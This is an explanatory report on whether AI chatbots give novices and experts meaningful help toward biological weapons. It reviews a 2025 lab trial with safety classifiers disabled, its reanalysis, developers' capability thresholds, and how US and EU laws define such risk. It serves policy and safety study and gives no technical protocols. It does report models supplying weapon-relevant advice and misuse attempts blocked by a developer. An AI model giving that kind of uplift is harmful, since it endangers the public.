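Carrying out even a good plan takes laboratory skills, such as keeping cells alive. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested this practical side in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. Their non-profit, Active Site, recruited 153 people around Boston with at most two weeks of relevant laboratory experience. Most were undergraduates, and about half studied a biological science.

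The researchers randomly assigned 77 participants to use language models as well as the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants had 39 four-hour sessions in a fully equipped laboratory. They worked alone on five tasks that together stand in for producing a virus from a known genetic sequence. The only training they received was in safety and, before being assigned to groups, four hours on how to use language models. They had to work out the methods themselves and choose materials from an inventory that included irrelevant items.

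The group with model access could use the best models that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI offered at the time, with safety classifiers (separate programs that block dangerous exchanges) switched off. The staff who judged the results didn't know which group a sample came from.

The researchers had chosen their main measure in advance, which was completion of the three core tasks. Four people with models managed it (5.2%), against five without (6.6%). The difference is one person, and statistically it means nothing. Hardly anybody succeeded in either group, which the researchers had not expected:

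| Completed the core tasks | Internet alone | With language models |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Researchers' assumption when planning the trial | 18.8% | 40.4% |
| Forecast by subject experts and superforecasters | 12.0% | 27.0% |
| Result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

With so few successes, the trial could easily have missed a real effect. Hong and colleagues calculate that it had only about a 36% chance of detecting an effect if models doubled the odds of success, and a 73% chance if they tripled them.

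The other measures mostly favoured the models. In cell culture (keeping cells alive and growing), 68.8% of the group with models succeeded, against 55.3% of the other group. The gap just missed the usual threshold for statistical significance, but it was significant among people who attended nearly every session. The group with models also succeeded about six days sooner, and a larger share of it reached 21 of the 22 intermediate steps tracked. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* calls the overall pattern "a positive trend".

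Participants in both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. As the weeks passed, those who had models came to think less of them, while those without models became more convinced that one would have helped.

### What the 1.4 estimate means

After the trial, the researchers combined the results of all five tasks in a statistical model. They estimated that access to language models multiplies a novice's chance of succeeding at a typical task of this kind by 1.42, with a 95% credible interval of 0.74 to 2.62.

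A ratio of 1 would mean that language models make no difference to a novice's chance of success. If the statistical model's assumptions are right, there is a 95% chance that the ratio lies within the interval, which ranges from a novice being about a quarter less likely to succeed with a language model to being more than two and a half times as likely. The researchers put the chance that the ratio is above 1 at 85.5%.

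A very large effect is therefore unlikely. If mid-2025 models had made novices five or ten times as likely to succeed at each task, the data would almost certainly look different. But a doubling is well within the interval, so the trial does not show that chatbots are harmless. The interval also includes values below 1, so the 1.4 is not an established effect.

The estimate also covers only one laboratory task, not the making of a finished weapon. The trial left out acquiring materials and setting up a laboratory, and it simplified some of the work. A ratio doesn't measure the absolute chance of success, since 1.4 times a very small chance is still very small. The ratio also can't be large for an easy task. More than half of the internet group succeeded at cell culture, so even a perfect assistant could not have doubled that rate.

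The researchers devised this analysis after seeing how few people had succeeded, so it deserves less weight than the main result. They also warn against treating the trial as an estimate of the worst that leading models could do.

### Clumsy hands or bad advice?

The novices may have failed because laboratory work takes hands-on practice, in which case better chatbots may not change the null result much. But if they failed because the chatbots' answers were misleading, newer models might do much better.

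Researchers from SecureBio and RAND re-examined the trial's chat transcripts and laboratory notebooks. They looked at one step of a core task, in which participants had to pick the right pieces of DNA from a set and choose a method for joining them. This step requires only analysis at a computer, so a model should be good at it. The original trial had recorded 56 people in the group with models as having asked for the correct materials, but only 12 of them finished the task, which made it look as though the rest had failed at the physical lab work.

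But many of the 56 had asked for several pieces, only some of which were right. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans report in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* that only 29 people used the right pieces and the right method in their last attempt. If 12 of those 29 succeeded, the success rate for the hands-on part was about 41% rather than 21%. Joe Torres, a senior author of the original trial, told the Hindustan Times that the models would often "rapidly produce answers that looked plausible but were wrong".

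The reanalysis makes it hard to attribute the null result to manual skill alone. But the 41% is probably too high an estimate for everybody, because people who chose correctly may also have been more careful at the bench. Rodriguez and colleagues accept that the others might have failed anyway. They also report that 2026 models no longer make several of the mistakes and handle badly worded questions better. They reasonably infer that a new trial could find more uplift, but by November 2026 nobody appeared to have published a laboratory trial of novices using these models.

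Tests without novices also provide evidence that models now give sound advice. The Hindustan Times reports that in December 2025 the UK's AI Security Institute found that major models could reliably write scientific protocols for making viruses and bacteria from genetic fragments. This shows that the instructions have improved, but not whether a beginner could follow them.

### How developers turn the evidence into thresholds

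Developers can't wait a year for a trial before releasing a model, so they use whatever evidence they have to judge whether it has reached a capability threshold in their safety policies.

Anthropic has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, CB-1 for known weapons and CB-2 for new ones. *CB Threat Models*, an unofficial summary of its policy, explains that a model reaches CB-1 if it can significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds, such as a science degree, to obtain and use weapons that could cause catastrophic damage. MCNAIR, which independently reviewed one of Anthropic's assessments, describes the CB-2 question as whether a model lets a well-resourced team replace the extremely specialised expertise needed to design and deploy a novel weapon.

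Anthropic treats its leading models as having reached CB-1 but not CB-2. It reached that conclusion about Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 in June 2026, and about Claude Opus 5 in July. But in the June system card, Anthropic calls the CB-2 finding "a much less clear judgment than for previous models" and says that Mythos 5 without safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors". A model can provide that uplift and still fall short of CB-2, because it can save a skilled team months of work without replacing the rare experts the team would need for a new weapon. However, the line between speeding up experts and replacing them is blurred, and Anthropic itself decides where to draw it.

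Anthropic's assessment of smaller models is milder. It says Claude Sonnet 5 gives "limited" help to people who could not otherwise develop such weapons, but that this is uncertain.

Anthropic again concluded that the later Mythos 5.1 had not reached CB-2. MCNAIR points out that this assessment depends heavily on tests that people have to run, and that the newest automated test for CB-2 it knew of dated from May 2026. Tests with skilled people are probably the right ones for this question, but they are slow and outsiders can seldom repeat them.

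OpenAI has treated its leading models as "High" in biology since July 2025, a level that covers helping novices with known threats. It did so as a precaution, without having shown that any novice could succeed. Anthropic's first use of stronger safeguards on Claude Opus 4 was also a precaution.

These decisions reverse the usual burden of proof. Researchers running a trial assume that a model makes no difference until they find strong evidence that it does, whereas a cautious developer assumes that a model might be dangerous until there is strong evidence that it isn't. The Active Site trial doesn't provide that evidence, because its interval includes a doubling. A company can therefore accept the null result and still keep its strictest safeguards. For the same reason, a company's announcement that a model has reached a threshold doesn't prove that the model gives anybody substantial uplift.

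The Irish Times' *Artificial intelligence* (2026) reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind are stepping up biological testing and vetting the users who get access to advanced capabilities.

### The dispute over what the results mean

Sceptics stress how much of biology is hands-on laboratory work. Michael Imperiale, a microbiologist at the University of Michigan, told the Hindustan Times that getting from genetic material to a working virus is not simple. Drew Endy, a synthetic biologist at Stanford, considers the effect of today's chatbots on biological risk relatively limited, according to enikos.gr's Greek summary of a *New York Times* analysis. He worries more about future models built for biological research. The null results from Amazon and Active Site fit the sceptics' view.

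In *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, SecureBio scientists Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak say they think sceptics lump together skills that differ greatly in difficulty. They estimate that a beginner can learn manual techniques in days with supervision or in weeks without. Following a whole protocol takes weeks to months, they estimate, and working out the cause of an undocumented failure takes years. They argue that the simplest route to misuse requires only the basic skills.

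The laboratory trial supports both sides. More than half of the participants who had only the internet learned cell culture within eight weeks, which surprised the researchers, who had expected learners to need a mentor. Yet only nine of the 153 participants completed the core tasks. SecureBio's argument depends mostly on the claim that an attacker could manage with basic skills alone, which is difficult to check in public because a convincing demonstration would be dangerous.

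Brent and McKelvey (2025), in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, also warn that relying on the need for hands-on skill as a barrier may create a false sense of security. They cite a Norwegian ultranationalist who carried out complex chemical syntheses to build a bomb. His success shows that a determined person can learn difficult practical work. But he worked with chemicals, which, unlike living organisms, don't die if the temperature is wrong, and one success is little evidence of how many others tried and failed.

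Researchers also disagree about whom to test. Most trials use novices, because the fear is that AI will help people make weapons they could never have made otherwise. But people with some training may gain more. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, suggests that they can ask more precise questions and judge the answers better. The older GPT-4 trial also found larger gains among trained people, though its results were not statistically significant. In a newer planning trial with 33 biologists who had doctorates, Anthropic found that those using Claude Mythos Preview scored 0.64 on average, against 0.37 for those with only the internet. Graders judged none of the plans fully viable. No published laboratory trial appears to have tested trained biologists, which is a serious gap because they would need the least help to become dangerous.

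How much that gap matters depends on how many trained people would want to attack anyone. David Manheim, who runs a non-profit working on long-term risks, told Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* that most people "don't want to do terrorism", and the article adds that those who do rarely have the expertise. That reasoning doesn't apply as well to governments. In September 2026 Anthropic said it had blocked several attempts by people who may have wanted to use pathogens as weapons, and some of the requests seem to have come from state laboratories, according to enikos.gr. The requests are evidence that skilled people are interested, but they don't show how much a model would have helped.

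The most common complaint about the trials is that they are out of date when they appear. Active Site's participants used models from the summer of 2025, but by the time the results came out in February 2026, companies had released better ones. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, says that preparing and running the trial took four people more than a year. A null result for an older model does not show that a newer one provides no uplift.

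Some people who work on the risk already expect much worse. Jason Hausenloy of the Center for AI Safety, which develops tests in virology and other fields, told the Irish Times that the coming year might bring "a real societal-scale bioweapon incident". None of the trials supports a prediction that specific. Models were already beating virologists on written tests when the forecasters in Active Site's study wrongly expected them to more than double the success rate. The case for large uplift from 2026 models rests on much the same reasoning from written test scores, which are now higher. It may be right this time, because the models have stopped making some of the mistakes that misled participants in 2025, but repeating the laboratory trial would be a far better check than another written test. METR believes a new trial could be quicker, now that one team has learned how to run one.

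## Can the statutory tests be applied to the evidence on uplift?

Researchers measure uplift by comparing what people achieve with a model and without one. American laws and bills use several phrases to connect a model to a weapon, and only some of those phrases require that comparison. The same results can therefore meet the standard in one law but not in another.

The oldest phrase is in the Federal Register's *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), the executive order that President Biden signed and President Trump later cancelled. Rep. Bob Latta, an Ohio Republican, offered another in June 2026 in the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33* (2026). Rival companies that agree to delay a product risk breaking antitrust law. The amendment would exempt them if they shared information about a dangerous AI model,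 or coordinated a delay, to reduce the danger. They would have to notify the Attorney General and the Federal Trade Commission in writing before coordinating a delay.

| Wording | Where it appears | What a tester would look at | Size of harm required |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| "substantially lowering the barrier of entry for non-experts" | Executive Order 14110 (2023, cancelled) | How much easier the task becomes for beginners | None |
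| "materially enabled" | California's SB 1047 (2024, vetoed) | Whether the model made the attack possible | "Mass casualties", with no number |
| "expert-level assistance" | California, New York and Illinois laws | The quality of the help, on the most natural reading | More than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or over $1 billion in property damage |
| assistance "that is not publicly available" | FRONTIER Act, section 2(6) (2026 bill) | Whether the user could get the same help elsewhere | The same as in the state laws |
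| "substantially facilitate" | House amendment (June 2026) | How far the model advances a weapons project, whoever runs it | None |

Under the state laws, a developer would prefer a narrow reading of the weapons clause, because a broad one gives it more to assess and report. Latta's amendment reverses that incentive. Companies that agreed on a delay and then faced an antitrust suit would have to prove that they acted in good faith and for a security purpose, so they would be arguing that a model was dangerous.

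In the state laws and the FRONTIER Act, the phrase about assistance is only one part of the definition. The developer's activity must also "materially contribute" to the casualties or damage. The law firm Crowell & Moring's summary of the Illinois law lists expert-level assistance as if it were an alternative to the 50 casualties, which would make the definition far broader than it is.

### Expert answers or expert results?

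"Expert-level assistance" could describe the quality of an answer or the gain to the person who receives it. If a model gives a beginner the advice a professor of virology would have given, but the beginner can't follow it, the assistance is expert-level only in the first sense.

If the phrase refers to the quality of the instruction, some models already meet it at least some of the time. Leading models outscore virologists on written troubleshooting questions, and graders in Amazon's planning trial rated the model's instruction as at least equal to an expert's in 19% of the biological cases. But the researchers in that trial found no material uplift for biological weapons, and the trials of novices have mostly not shown that models meet the phrase if it refers to how much the instruction improves what a user can do.

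The wording favours reading "expert-level" as a description of the help's quality, because the definition covers the help's effects separately by requiring a material contribution. A developer's lawyer could reply that help nobody can use is not assistance, and that the experts who advised California wanted policymakers to focus on added risk. On that argument, advice that is useless to everyone who asks for it might not count, but the phrase probably still wouldn't be a test of measured uplift.

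Reading the phrase this way leaves two gaps. First, the laws do not specify what kind of expert they mean. A working virologist knows a great deal about growing viruses but may know nothing about weapons, and very few living scientists have built one. Second, the laws do not specify how often the model must perform at that level. A model that gives one expert answer in five might be dangerous enough, since a patient user can keep asking, but only if the user can recognise the good answer. Chatbots in the Active Site laboratory trial often gave novices plausible advice that was wrong.

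An expert-level threshold may also miss some of the help that matters most to a beginner. SecureBio's scientists argue that the simplest route to misuse needs only basic skills. If they are right, weeks of coaching in elementary technique could add more danger than one brilliant insight into virology, yet a developer could say that none of the coaching was expert-level. The executive order's wording would have fitted this case better, because it focused on how much the model lowered the barrier.

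A suggestion in *Guide to SB 1047* takes the opposite approach. It would have exempted information that a human expert could obtain, arguing that because some people can already write computer viruses, a model should be allowed to write them too. Its proposer was unsure about extending the exemption beyond cyber risks, with good reason. Most attackers can't recruit a virologist, and the worry is that a chatbot could stand in for one.

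### How much of a cause is "material"?

Courts sometimes hold that an attacker's deliberate crime breaks the legal link between someone else's earlier act and the harm. That can hardly be the general rule for the weapons clause, because the clause would then almost never apply to the misuse it was written for.

The harder problem is how large the model's share must be, because the laws give no percentage. In California negligence cases, judges tell jurors that a "substantial factor" must be more than remote or trivial but need not be the only cause. A court might well read "materially contribute" roughly the same way. If so, a model that found the one mistake holding up a project would have contributed materially, even if the attacker did everything else.

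A stricter court might require proof that the attack would have failed without the model. Courts have faced a similar problem in cases about chemicals and cancer, where the only evidence that an exposure caused one person's illness may be statistical. Some have required studies showing that the exposure at least doubled the risk, because a particular case is more likely than not to have been caused by the exposure only above that point. Active Site's estimate for language models is a ratio of 1.42, which is below two, but its interval of 0.74 to 2.62 includes two. The best laboratory trial so far therefore can't settle the matter under the strict approach. The ratio matters much less under the looser approach, because a contribution can be more than trivial without being decisive.

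In a real case, investigators would have better evidence than a ratio. They could read the attacker's chats and see where he was stuck, what information he got from the model, and whether he then got past the problem. A developer assessing the risk in advance has no such record, so it has to rely on trials and judgement.

The California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (SB 1047, 2024) would have required more, because the model had to have "caused or materially enabled" the weapons harm. Enabling something normally means making it possible, while contributing to it only means helping. If a model only saves a skilled team several months on a weapon the team could have built anyway, the model has contributed to the attack, but it is a stretch to say that it enabled the attack. Some of the uplift that Anthropic attributes to Mythos 5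 may be of this kind.

"Contribute" also works better when help overlaps. If an attacker asks two companies' chatbots the same question and gets the same correct answer from both, he would have succeeded with only one of them. A strict test would therefore clear both companies, but a court asking whether each made a real contribution could hold that both did.

### How likely is a "material" risk?

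The laws cover only a "foreseeable and material" risk. For the largest developers, foreseeability is easier to show than materiality, because they have published warnings about this danger. CNHI's *Illinois bill regulating powerful AI models advances* reports that Scott Wisor, policy director of the non-profit Secure AI, testified that three leading companies had found in their own evaluations that their models could meaningfully assist in building a biological weapon. Wisor was arguing for the bill, and "could" leaves much uncertain about how likely that is. But a company that has published such a finding would struggle to argue later that nobody could have foreseen the risk.

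"Material" is much harder to define, because none of the laws specifies a probability. One approach comes from securities law. In *Basic v. Levinson* (1988), the Supreme Court held that whether a possible merger is material to investors depends on both how likely it is and how large it would be. A similar test here would treat a small chance of an epidemic as material, but not an equally small chance of an attack that injures 55 people. The FRONTIER Act, as the U.S. House of Representatives published it in July 2026, uses the "probability and magnitude" of catastrophic risks to describe adequate safeguards, but not to define catastrophic risk.

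The laws also don't specify the period over which risk should be measured. A risk of one in 70 each year grows to about one in 15 over five years, so a developer that assesses only the first year after release will report a much lower risk than one that assesses the whole period in which people will use the model.

Safeguards also make the tests harder to apply. The executive order disregarded them, while SB 1047's testing procedure would have considered them "as appropriate". Under the state laws, developers describe their capability thresholds and mitigations separately, which suggests they should first assess what the model can do. But their definition of catastrophic risk refers to the risk from the developer's actual conduct, including deployment. A company that deploys a model behind effective filters creates less risk than one that publishes the weights. A developer could therefore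 correctly say both that its model has reached a dangerous threshold and that releasing it creates no catastrophic risk.

If a bill leaves the probability open, each side of a political argument can supply its own. Opponents of SB 1047 claimed that developers would have to "prove" or "guarantee" that no use of a model could cause catastrophic harm. Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California's AI safety bill* calls this false, but agrees that such a guarantee would be virtually impossible to give. If the bill had stated a figure, its opponents could not have made the claim so easily, but legislators would have had to defend the figure.

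### Public facts and private problems

All three state laws exclude risk from information that is publicly accessible in "substantially similar form" from a source other than a foundation model. Nearly every fact that a biologist uses is in print somewhere, so the effect of the exclusion depends on whether a court compares individual facts or whole answers. If it compares facts, the exclusion covers almost anything a chatbot is likely to tell a beginner about biology, and the weapons clause applies to little. Chatbots usually write a new answer for each user, so the exclusion covers little more than copied passages if the court compares whole answers.

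A user whose experiment has failed three times might describe to a model what he did. The answer he gets narrows dozens of possible causes to two likely ones, combines advice from a manual with a remark in a research paper, and sets out what to check first. Every fact in it is public, but nobody has published the answer because nobody else has had exactly his problem.

A developer would argue that the model only saved the user some reading, and that manuals contain troubleshooting tables. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic made a similar point when they told the New York Times that their chatbots' answers to biosecurity experts reflected public information. The state would stress the word "form" and argue that thirty papers scattered across specialist journals do not have substantially the same form as one paragraph about this user's mistake.

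Copyright law, where "substantially similar" is a familiar phrase, gives the state some support. Anyone may copy facts, but an original selection or arrangement of them can be protected, so courts are used to treating a selection as more than its parts. The comparison is limited because the AI laws are concerned with danger rather than originality, and an unoriginal selection could be very useful to an attacker.

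The most workable question is probably whether the user could have found equivalent help in public sources with reasonable effort. A trial with an internet-only group comes close to testing that. A developer could cite the Active Site trial, in which people with only the internet completed the core tasks about as often as people with models. The state could cite Zhang's desk-based study, in which novices with models answered far more questions correctly. However, the exclusion depends on where the information is, not on how people perform, so a court wouldn't have to accept either study as an answer.

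SB 1047's "ordinary person" wording came closer to this approach. *My takes on SB 1047* pointed out that a company could have been liable under that wording for supplying public information that an ordinary person could not get. Under the state laws, a developer has a better argument that an obscure paper counts as public.

The exclusion also covers only "information that a frontier model outputs". An AI agent can run software or operate laboratory equipment, as an OpenAI model did when it used a robot to join pieces of DNA. A published protocol is a public source for the instructions, but not for the work of carrying them out. The exclusion will probably protect developers less as models do more of that work.

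### Why other AI models don't count as public sources

A developer can't claim the exclusion on the grounds that a rival's chatbot already gives the same dangerous advice. This may seem strange, since uplift is supposed to mean help beyond what is otherwise available, and a user who can already get the advice from several chatbots gains little from one more.

Comparing each model with a world that has no foundation models prevents a company from arguing that other companies' models already offered the same help. Suppose five companies release models that give the same help. Measured against the other four, none adds anything, yet together they may have added a great deal. The comparison also prevents the first company to release a dangerous model from lowering the standard for everyone after it.

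One objection is that the rule can hold a developer responsible for a risk it cannot reduce. If anyone can download an equally capable model for free, withholding one more may change nothing. This would be a serious objection to a ban, but it is weaker against the state laws, which mainly require the developer to assess the risk and publish a summary. The developer can mention there that similar models are already available.

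The line between AI and other sources will also become harder to draw. People post chatbot answers on public websites, and others cite them. A developer could argue that a web page repeating a model's advice is a separate source. If so, the exclusion would grow as people publish more model output. The state could reply that the page only repeats what a foundation model produced. Most specialised biological design tools, by contrast, are probably not foundation models, so their published results would count as public sources.

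The FRONTIER Act keeps the exclusion from the state laws, including the part that disregards foundation models. But its weapons clause covers only assistance "that is not publicly available", with no such qualification. A developer could argue that a rival's chatbot makes the assistance publicly available, so the weapons clause doesn't apply and the exclusion is irrelevant. The government could answer, probably with the better argument, that this reading would defeat the exclusion's careful wording. Adding the same qualification to the weapons clause would remove the doubt.

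The FRONTIER Act also refers to the "development" of a weapon, where the state laws refer to its "creation". "Development" more clearly includes design and early experiments, so the bill may cover help given before anyone has made anything.

### A worked example

Suppose in one year ten people, each working alone, try to make and release a biological weapon. Without a model, each has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing more than 50 casualties. All ten use the same frontier model, and its safeguards fail. The number of attempts and the baseline are invented, but the multipliers below are the central estimate and the ends of the interval from the Active Site trial.

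| | No model | Multiplier 0.74 | Multiplier 1.42 | Multiplier 2.62 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chance that one attempt succeeds | 0.10% | 0.07% | 0.14% | 0.26% |
| Chance of at least one successful attack in the year | 1.0% | 0.7% | 1.4% | 2.6% |
| Share of successes that would have failed without the model | Not applicable | None | 30% | 62% |

The last row is one minus the reciprocal of the multiplier. This calculation assumes that the model never ruins an attempt that would otherwise have worked.

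Suppose also that the model's answers are as good as an expert's, that it assembles them from public papers to fit each user's problem, and that a rival's chatbot gives the same help. The legal results would then look roughly like this:

| Test | Multiplier 1.42 | Multiplier 2.62 | What decides it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Substantially lowers the barrier | Probably not | Probably yes | How much beginners gain |
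| Materially enables the harm | Doubtful | Probably yes | Whether the attack depended on the model |
| Gives expert-level assistance | Yes | Yes | The quality of the answers |
| Materially contributes | Probably yes | Yes | Whether the help was more than trivial |
| Falls outside the public-information exclusion | Disputed | Disputed | Whether a court compares facts or whole answers |
| Gives assistance that is not publicly available | Disputed | Disputed | The same, plus the status of the rival's chatbot |
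| Substantially facilitates a weapon | Doubtful | Probably yes | How far the project advances |

A better trial that narrowed the estimate of the multiplier would make it easier to apply the tests in the first, second and last rows. It would help little with the "expert-level assistance" test and might not settle the arguments about public information, which are mostly about what the words mean.

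Even with an exact multiplier, the developer would still have to decide whether the risk is material. It could report either a 1.4% chance of a successful attack or an added chance of 0.4 percentage points. The statutory wording slightly supports using the larger number, because it refers to the risk of harm to which the developer's activity contributes, and in this example the model helped with every attempt. California's focus on marginal risk supports using the smaller one.

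The number of attempts matters just as much. If 100 people tried instead of ten, the yearly chance at a multiplier of 1.42 would be about 13%. None of the uplift trials measured how many people want to attack, so a developer needs threat intelligence as well as biological evidence to apply the definition.

The example also applies a multiplier for a single laboratory task to a whole weapons project. Modest gains at each step of a project could compound into a large gain overall. Suppose the project has three separate hurdles and a beginner has a 10% chance of passing each, which again makes the overall chance one in 1,000. If a model multiplies each of those chances by 1.42, the overall chance nearly triples to 0.29%, and 65% of the successes, more than half, would have failed without the model.

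That calculation is probably too pessimistic, because it assumes that a model helps equally at every step, and the trial didn't cover acquiring materials or setting up a laboratory. But a developer that reported only a "42% improvement" could understate the danger just as badly. Two companies acting in good faith could therefore use the same trial and disagree about whether the model meets a doubling test.

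### Should the standard be vague or precise?

The usual defence of vague standards is that they adapt, since a term like "expert-level" still has a meaning when the models change. Active Site's results described models that were already out of date when the results were published. If a legislature had written a particular test into law in 2025, every leading model might now pass it, or it might no longer measure anything useful.

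A detailed standard could also help attackers. A statute listing the abilities that make a model a weapons risk would be a public guide, written with experts' help, to what an attacker needs. Vague wording lets developers and officials keep the details confidential.

Neither argument requires wording as open as the current laws use. An agency could update a precise standard every year, and the FRONTIER Act would have a Commerce official review the minimum requirements for frameworks annually. A standard can also specify a method precisely without naming any pathogen. An attacker would learn nothing about biology from Amazon's test for "material" uplift, which set a minimum statistical gain in advance.

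Supporters of precision stress fair notice, the principle that people should be able to tell in advance what a law requires. A law that is too vague can violate the constitutional right to due process. In *Johnson v. United States* (2015), the Supreme Court struck down part of a sentencing law that depended on a "serious potential risk of physical injury", largely because judges had to estimate the risk of an imagined typical crime. A developer forecasting the first AI-assisted biological attack has a similar problem. Still, a challenge to the state AI laws would probably fail. *Johnson* concerned prison terms, the Court accepted that judges can apply terms such as "substantial risk" to real conduct, and courts tolerate more vagueness in business regulation with civil penalties.

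The uncertainty may be worse for employees than for companies, which at least know what they promised in their own frameworks. California and Illinois protect a whistleblower who reports a danger, rather than a breach of the rules, only if she has reasonable cause to believe that the danger results from a catastrophic risk. An engineer who sees alarming test results must guess whether a court would consider that belief reasonable, and she may lose her job if she guesses wrong.

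The stronger argument for precision is that it lets outsiders check compliance. SB 1047 would have required safety protocols to state their requirements objectively and in enough detail for a third party to "readily ascertain" whether the developer had followed them. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, the July 2025 draft of SB 53 would have made developers describe how far outsiders could reproduce their risk assessments. The committee's September 2025 list of what a framework must contain does not include that requirement.

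Precise tests have a weakness too, because companies can design their trials around them. If the law covered only models that produced a statistically significant uplift, a developer could run a small trial and probably find no significant uplift. Even the Active Site trial could easily have missed a doubling of the odds. A good rule would have to specify the size of the trial and how hard testers must try to draw out the model's abilities, and treat an inconclusive result differently from a reassuring one.

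The March 2024 version of California's SB 1047 would have created a state division to issue guidance and standards for developers. The division would also have drafted model jury instructions for lawsuits by people injured by a model's hazardous capability, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024). This would have let the statute keep its broad wording while officials explained how to apply it. Similar guidance would suit the term "expert-level assistance", which badly needs examples.

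### Who decides?

At present, the developer largely sets its own thresholds. No official has to approve the capability thresholds in its SB 53 framework. The FRONTIER Act likewise refers to the developer's own risk thresholds, though these would have to meet the federal minimum requirements.

Developers' thresholds don't have to use the statutory wording, and Anthropic's don't. Its CB-1 threshold concerns how much a model helps people with basic technical backgrounds, which is closer to the cancelled executive order than to the statute's "expert-level assistance". This is arguably a better test, because it concerns what people can do with the help. But as a result, the statutory phrase may have little influence on the most important decision, which is when stronger safeguards apply.

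Illinois will add auditors in 2028. The Illinois General Assembly's *Amendment to Senate Bill 315* (2026) requires the auditor to report whether the developer has "substantially complied" with the rules on frameworks and disclosures, explain any material deviations, and describe the audit methods. Judging the developer's threshold will be harder than checking that it ran the tests it promised. The framework must address capabilities that "could pose a catastrophic risk", so an auditor might object to a threshold that only a model able to build a weapon unaided would reach. The auditor would probably defer to the developer on any less extreme threshold, because the law gives no figure to compare it with.

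*What is the worst-case scenario for AI?* (2025), a Vox article reposted by QOSHE, said during California's debate over SB 53 that courts would be left to decide fault in practice. But only the attorney general can seek penalties under SB 53. The same is true in Illinois, where victims cannot sue under the state's act, according to a summary by the technology vendor Carahsoft.

An attorney general could sue a developer for falsely claiming that its model posed no catastrophic risk. The definition's vague wording strengthens the defence that the statement was reasonable and made in good faith, because a developer can reasonably read "material" or "substantially similar" in several ways. The attorney general would have an easier case if the developer's private test results contradicted its public summary, since the court could compare the two documents without settling what the definition means.

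The first ruling might come from a dismissed employee's lawsuit. Whistleblowers can sue for retaliation without waiting for the attorney general, and their cases don't require an attack or 50 casualties. To decide whether an engineer had reasonable cause to fear a catastrophic risk, a judge would have to say at least roughly what "catastrophic risk" covers. The judge wouldn't have to decide whether the risk was real, because a reasonable belief would be enough.

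## How do the European Union and other jurisdictions define the same risk?

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, has no separate definition of weapons harm. It covers biological weapons under "systemic risk", which also includes threats to democratic processes and disruption of critical sectors. To find out what the Act requires for weapons risk, a company has to read its articles, its recitals (introductory paragraphs that help courts interpret a law but create no duties) and a voluntary code of practice. The Act applies to any company that supplies an AI model in the EU, wherever the company is based. A regulator can demand a developer's evidence about weapons risk and reject the developer's conclusion.

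### Systemic risk in the Act

*Article 3* defines a systemic risk as one that is "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose AI models. The risk must significantly affect the EU market, either through the models' reach or through actual or reasonably foreseeable harm to public health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. It must also be able to spread "at scale across the value chain", through the businesses that build products on a model and on to their customers.

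This wording fits a flaw that thousands of products inherit better than it fits one person planning an attack with a chatbot. A developer could argue that one person's plot doesn't spread along any value chain. The Commission, which enforces these rules, would probably answer that the dangerous capability does spread, because every product built on the model may have it.

*Recital 110* of the EU's AI Act names chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks among those that need attention, "such as the ways in which barriers to entry can be lowered" for developing, acquiring or using weapons. President Biden's cancelled executive order used similar words but referred to non-experts, while the recital could also cover barriers that stop professionals. The European Commission's question-and-answer document, *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024), lists lower barriers to chemical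 or biological weapons as its first example of a systemic risk.

Article 3 also defines "risk" as the combination of the probability and the severity of harm. The American state laws leave open whether a small chance of an epidemic is a "material" risk. The European definition gives no formula either, but it makes clear that severity counts as well as probability.

The EU AI Act defines "high-impact capabilities" as those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced models, so the standard rises whenever a better model appears. A model released in 2026 that gives real help with a pathogen may be far behind the leading models by 2028. Its developer could then argue that its capabilities are no longer high-impact, although its advice is as dangerous as before. A regulator could contest this argument because the European Commission accepts, in its questions and answers on the Act,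 that models below the state of the art may also pose systemic risks, for example through their reach.

### Which models, and which duties

*Article 51*, in the Future of Life Institute's copy of the Act, presumes that a general-purpose model has high-impact capabilities if its training used more than 10^25 operations. That is a tenth of the American figure, and there is no revenue test. A start-up with no duties under SB 53 could therefore have the full set in Europe. According to Taylor Wessing's *Obligations on GPAI providers*, it could try to avoid them by showing the Commission that its model poses no systemic risk because of the model's particular characteristics.

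The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold if its capabilities or impact are equivalent, either on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of scientists. A small model can therefore come under the law because of a dangerous capability, which neither the state laws nor the FRONTIER Act would allow. However, the EU AI Act covers only models that display "significant generality", so a biological design tool trained only on protein sequences would probably not be covered in Europe either.

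The independent experts who led the drafting of the code's safety chapter assumed that only 5 to 15 companies would have these duties. In a statement that accompanies the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, they warned that the 10^25 threshold might soon cover hundreds of models, and urged the Commission to consider raising it or to make exemptions quicker. Either change would save a lot of paperwork on unremarkable models, but it is more worrying for biological weapons, because an attacker doesn't need the newest model if an older one is good enough.

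*Article 55*, also in the Future of Life Institute's copy, gives a company with a covered model four duties. The company must evaluate the model, including through adversarial testing; protect the model and its physical infrastructure against cyberattack; report serious incidents without undue delay; and "assess and mitigate" possible systemic risks from developing, supplying or using the model.

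### How the Code of Practice describes weapons risk

The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the Commission published in July 2025, sets out procedures for meeting those duties. Companies can sign it to help show that they comply with the Act. CBRN is one of four risks that its safety chapter requires every signatory to assess, so a signatory can't use the argument about value chains to leave weapons out of its assessment.

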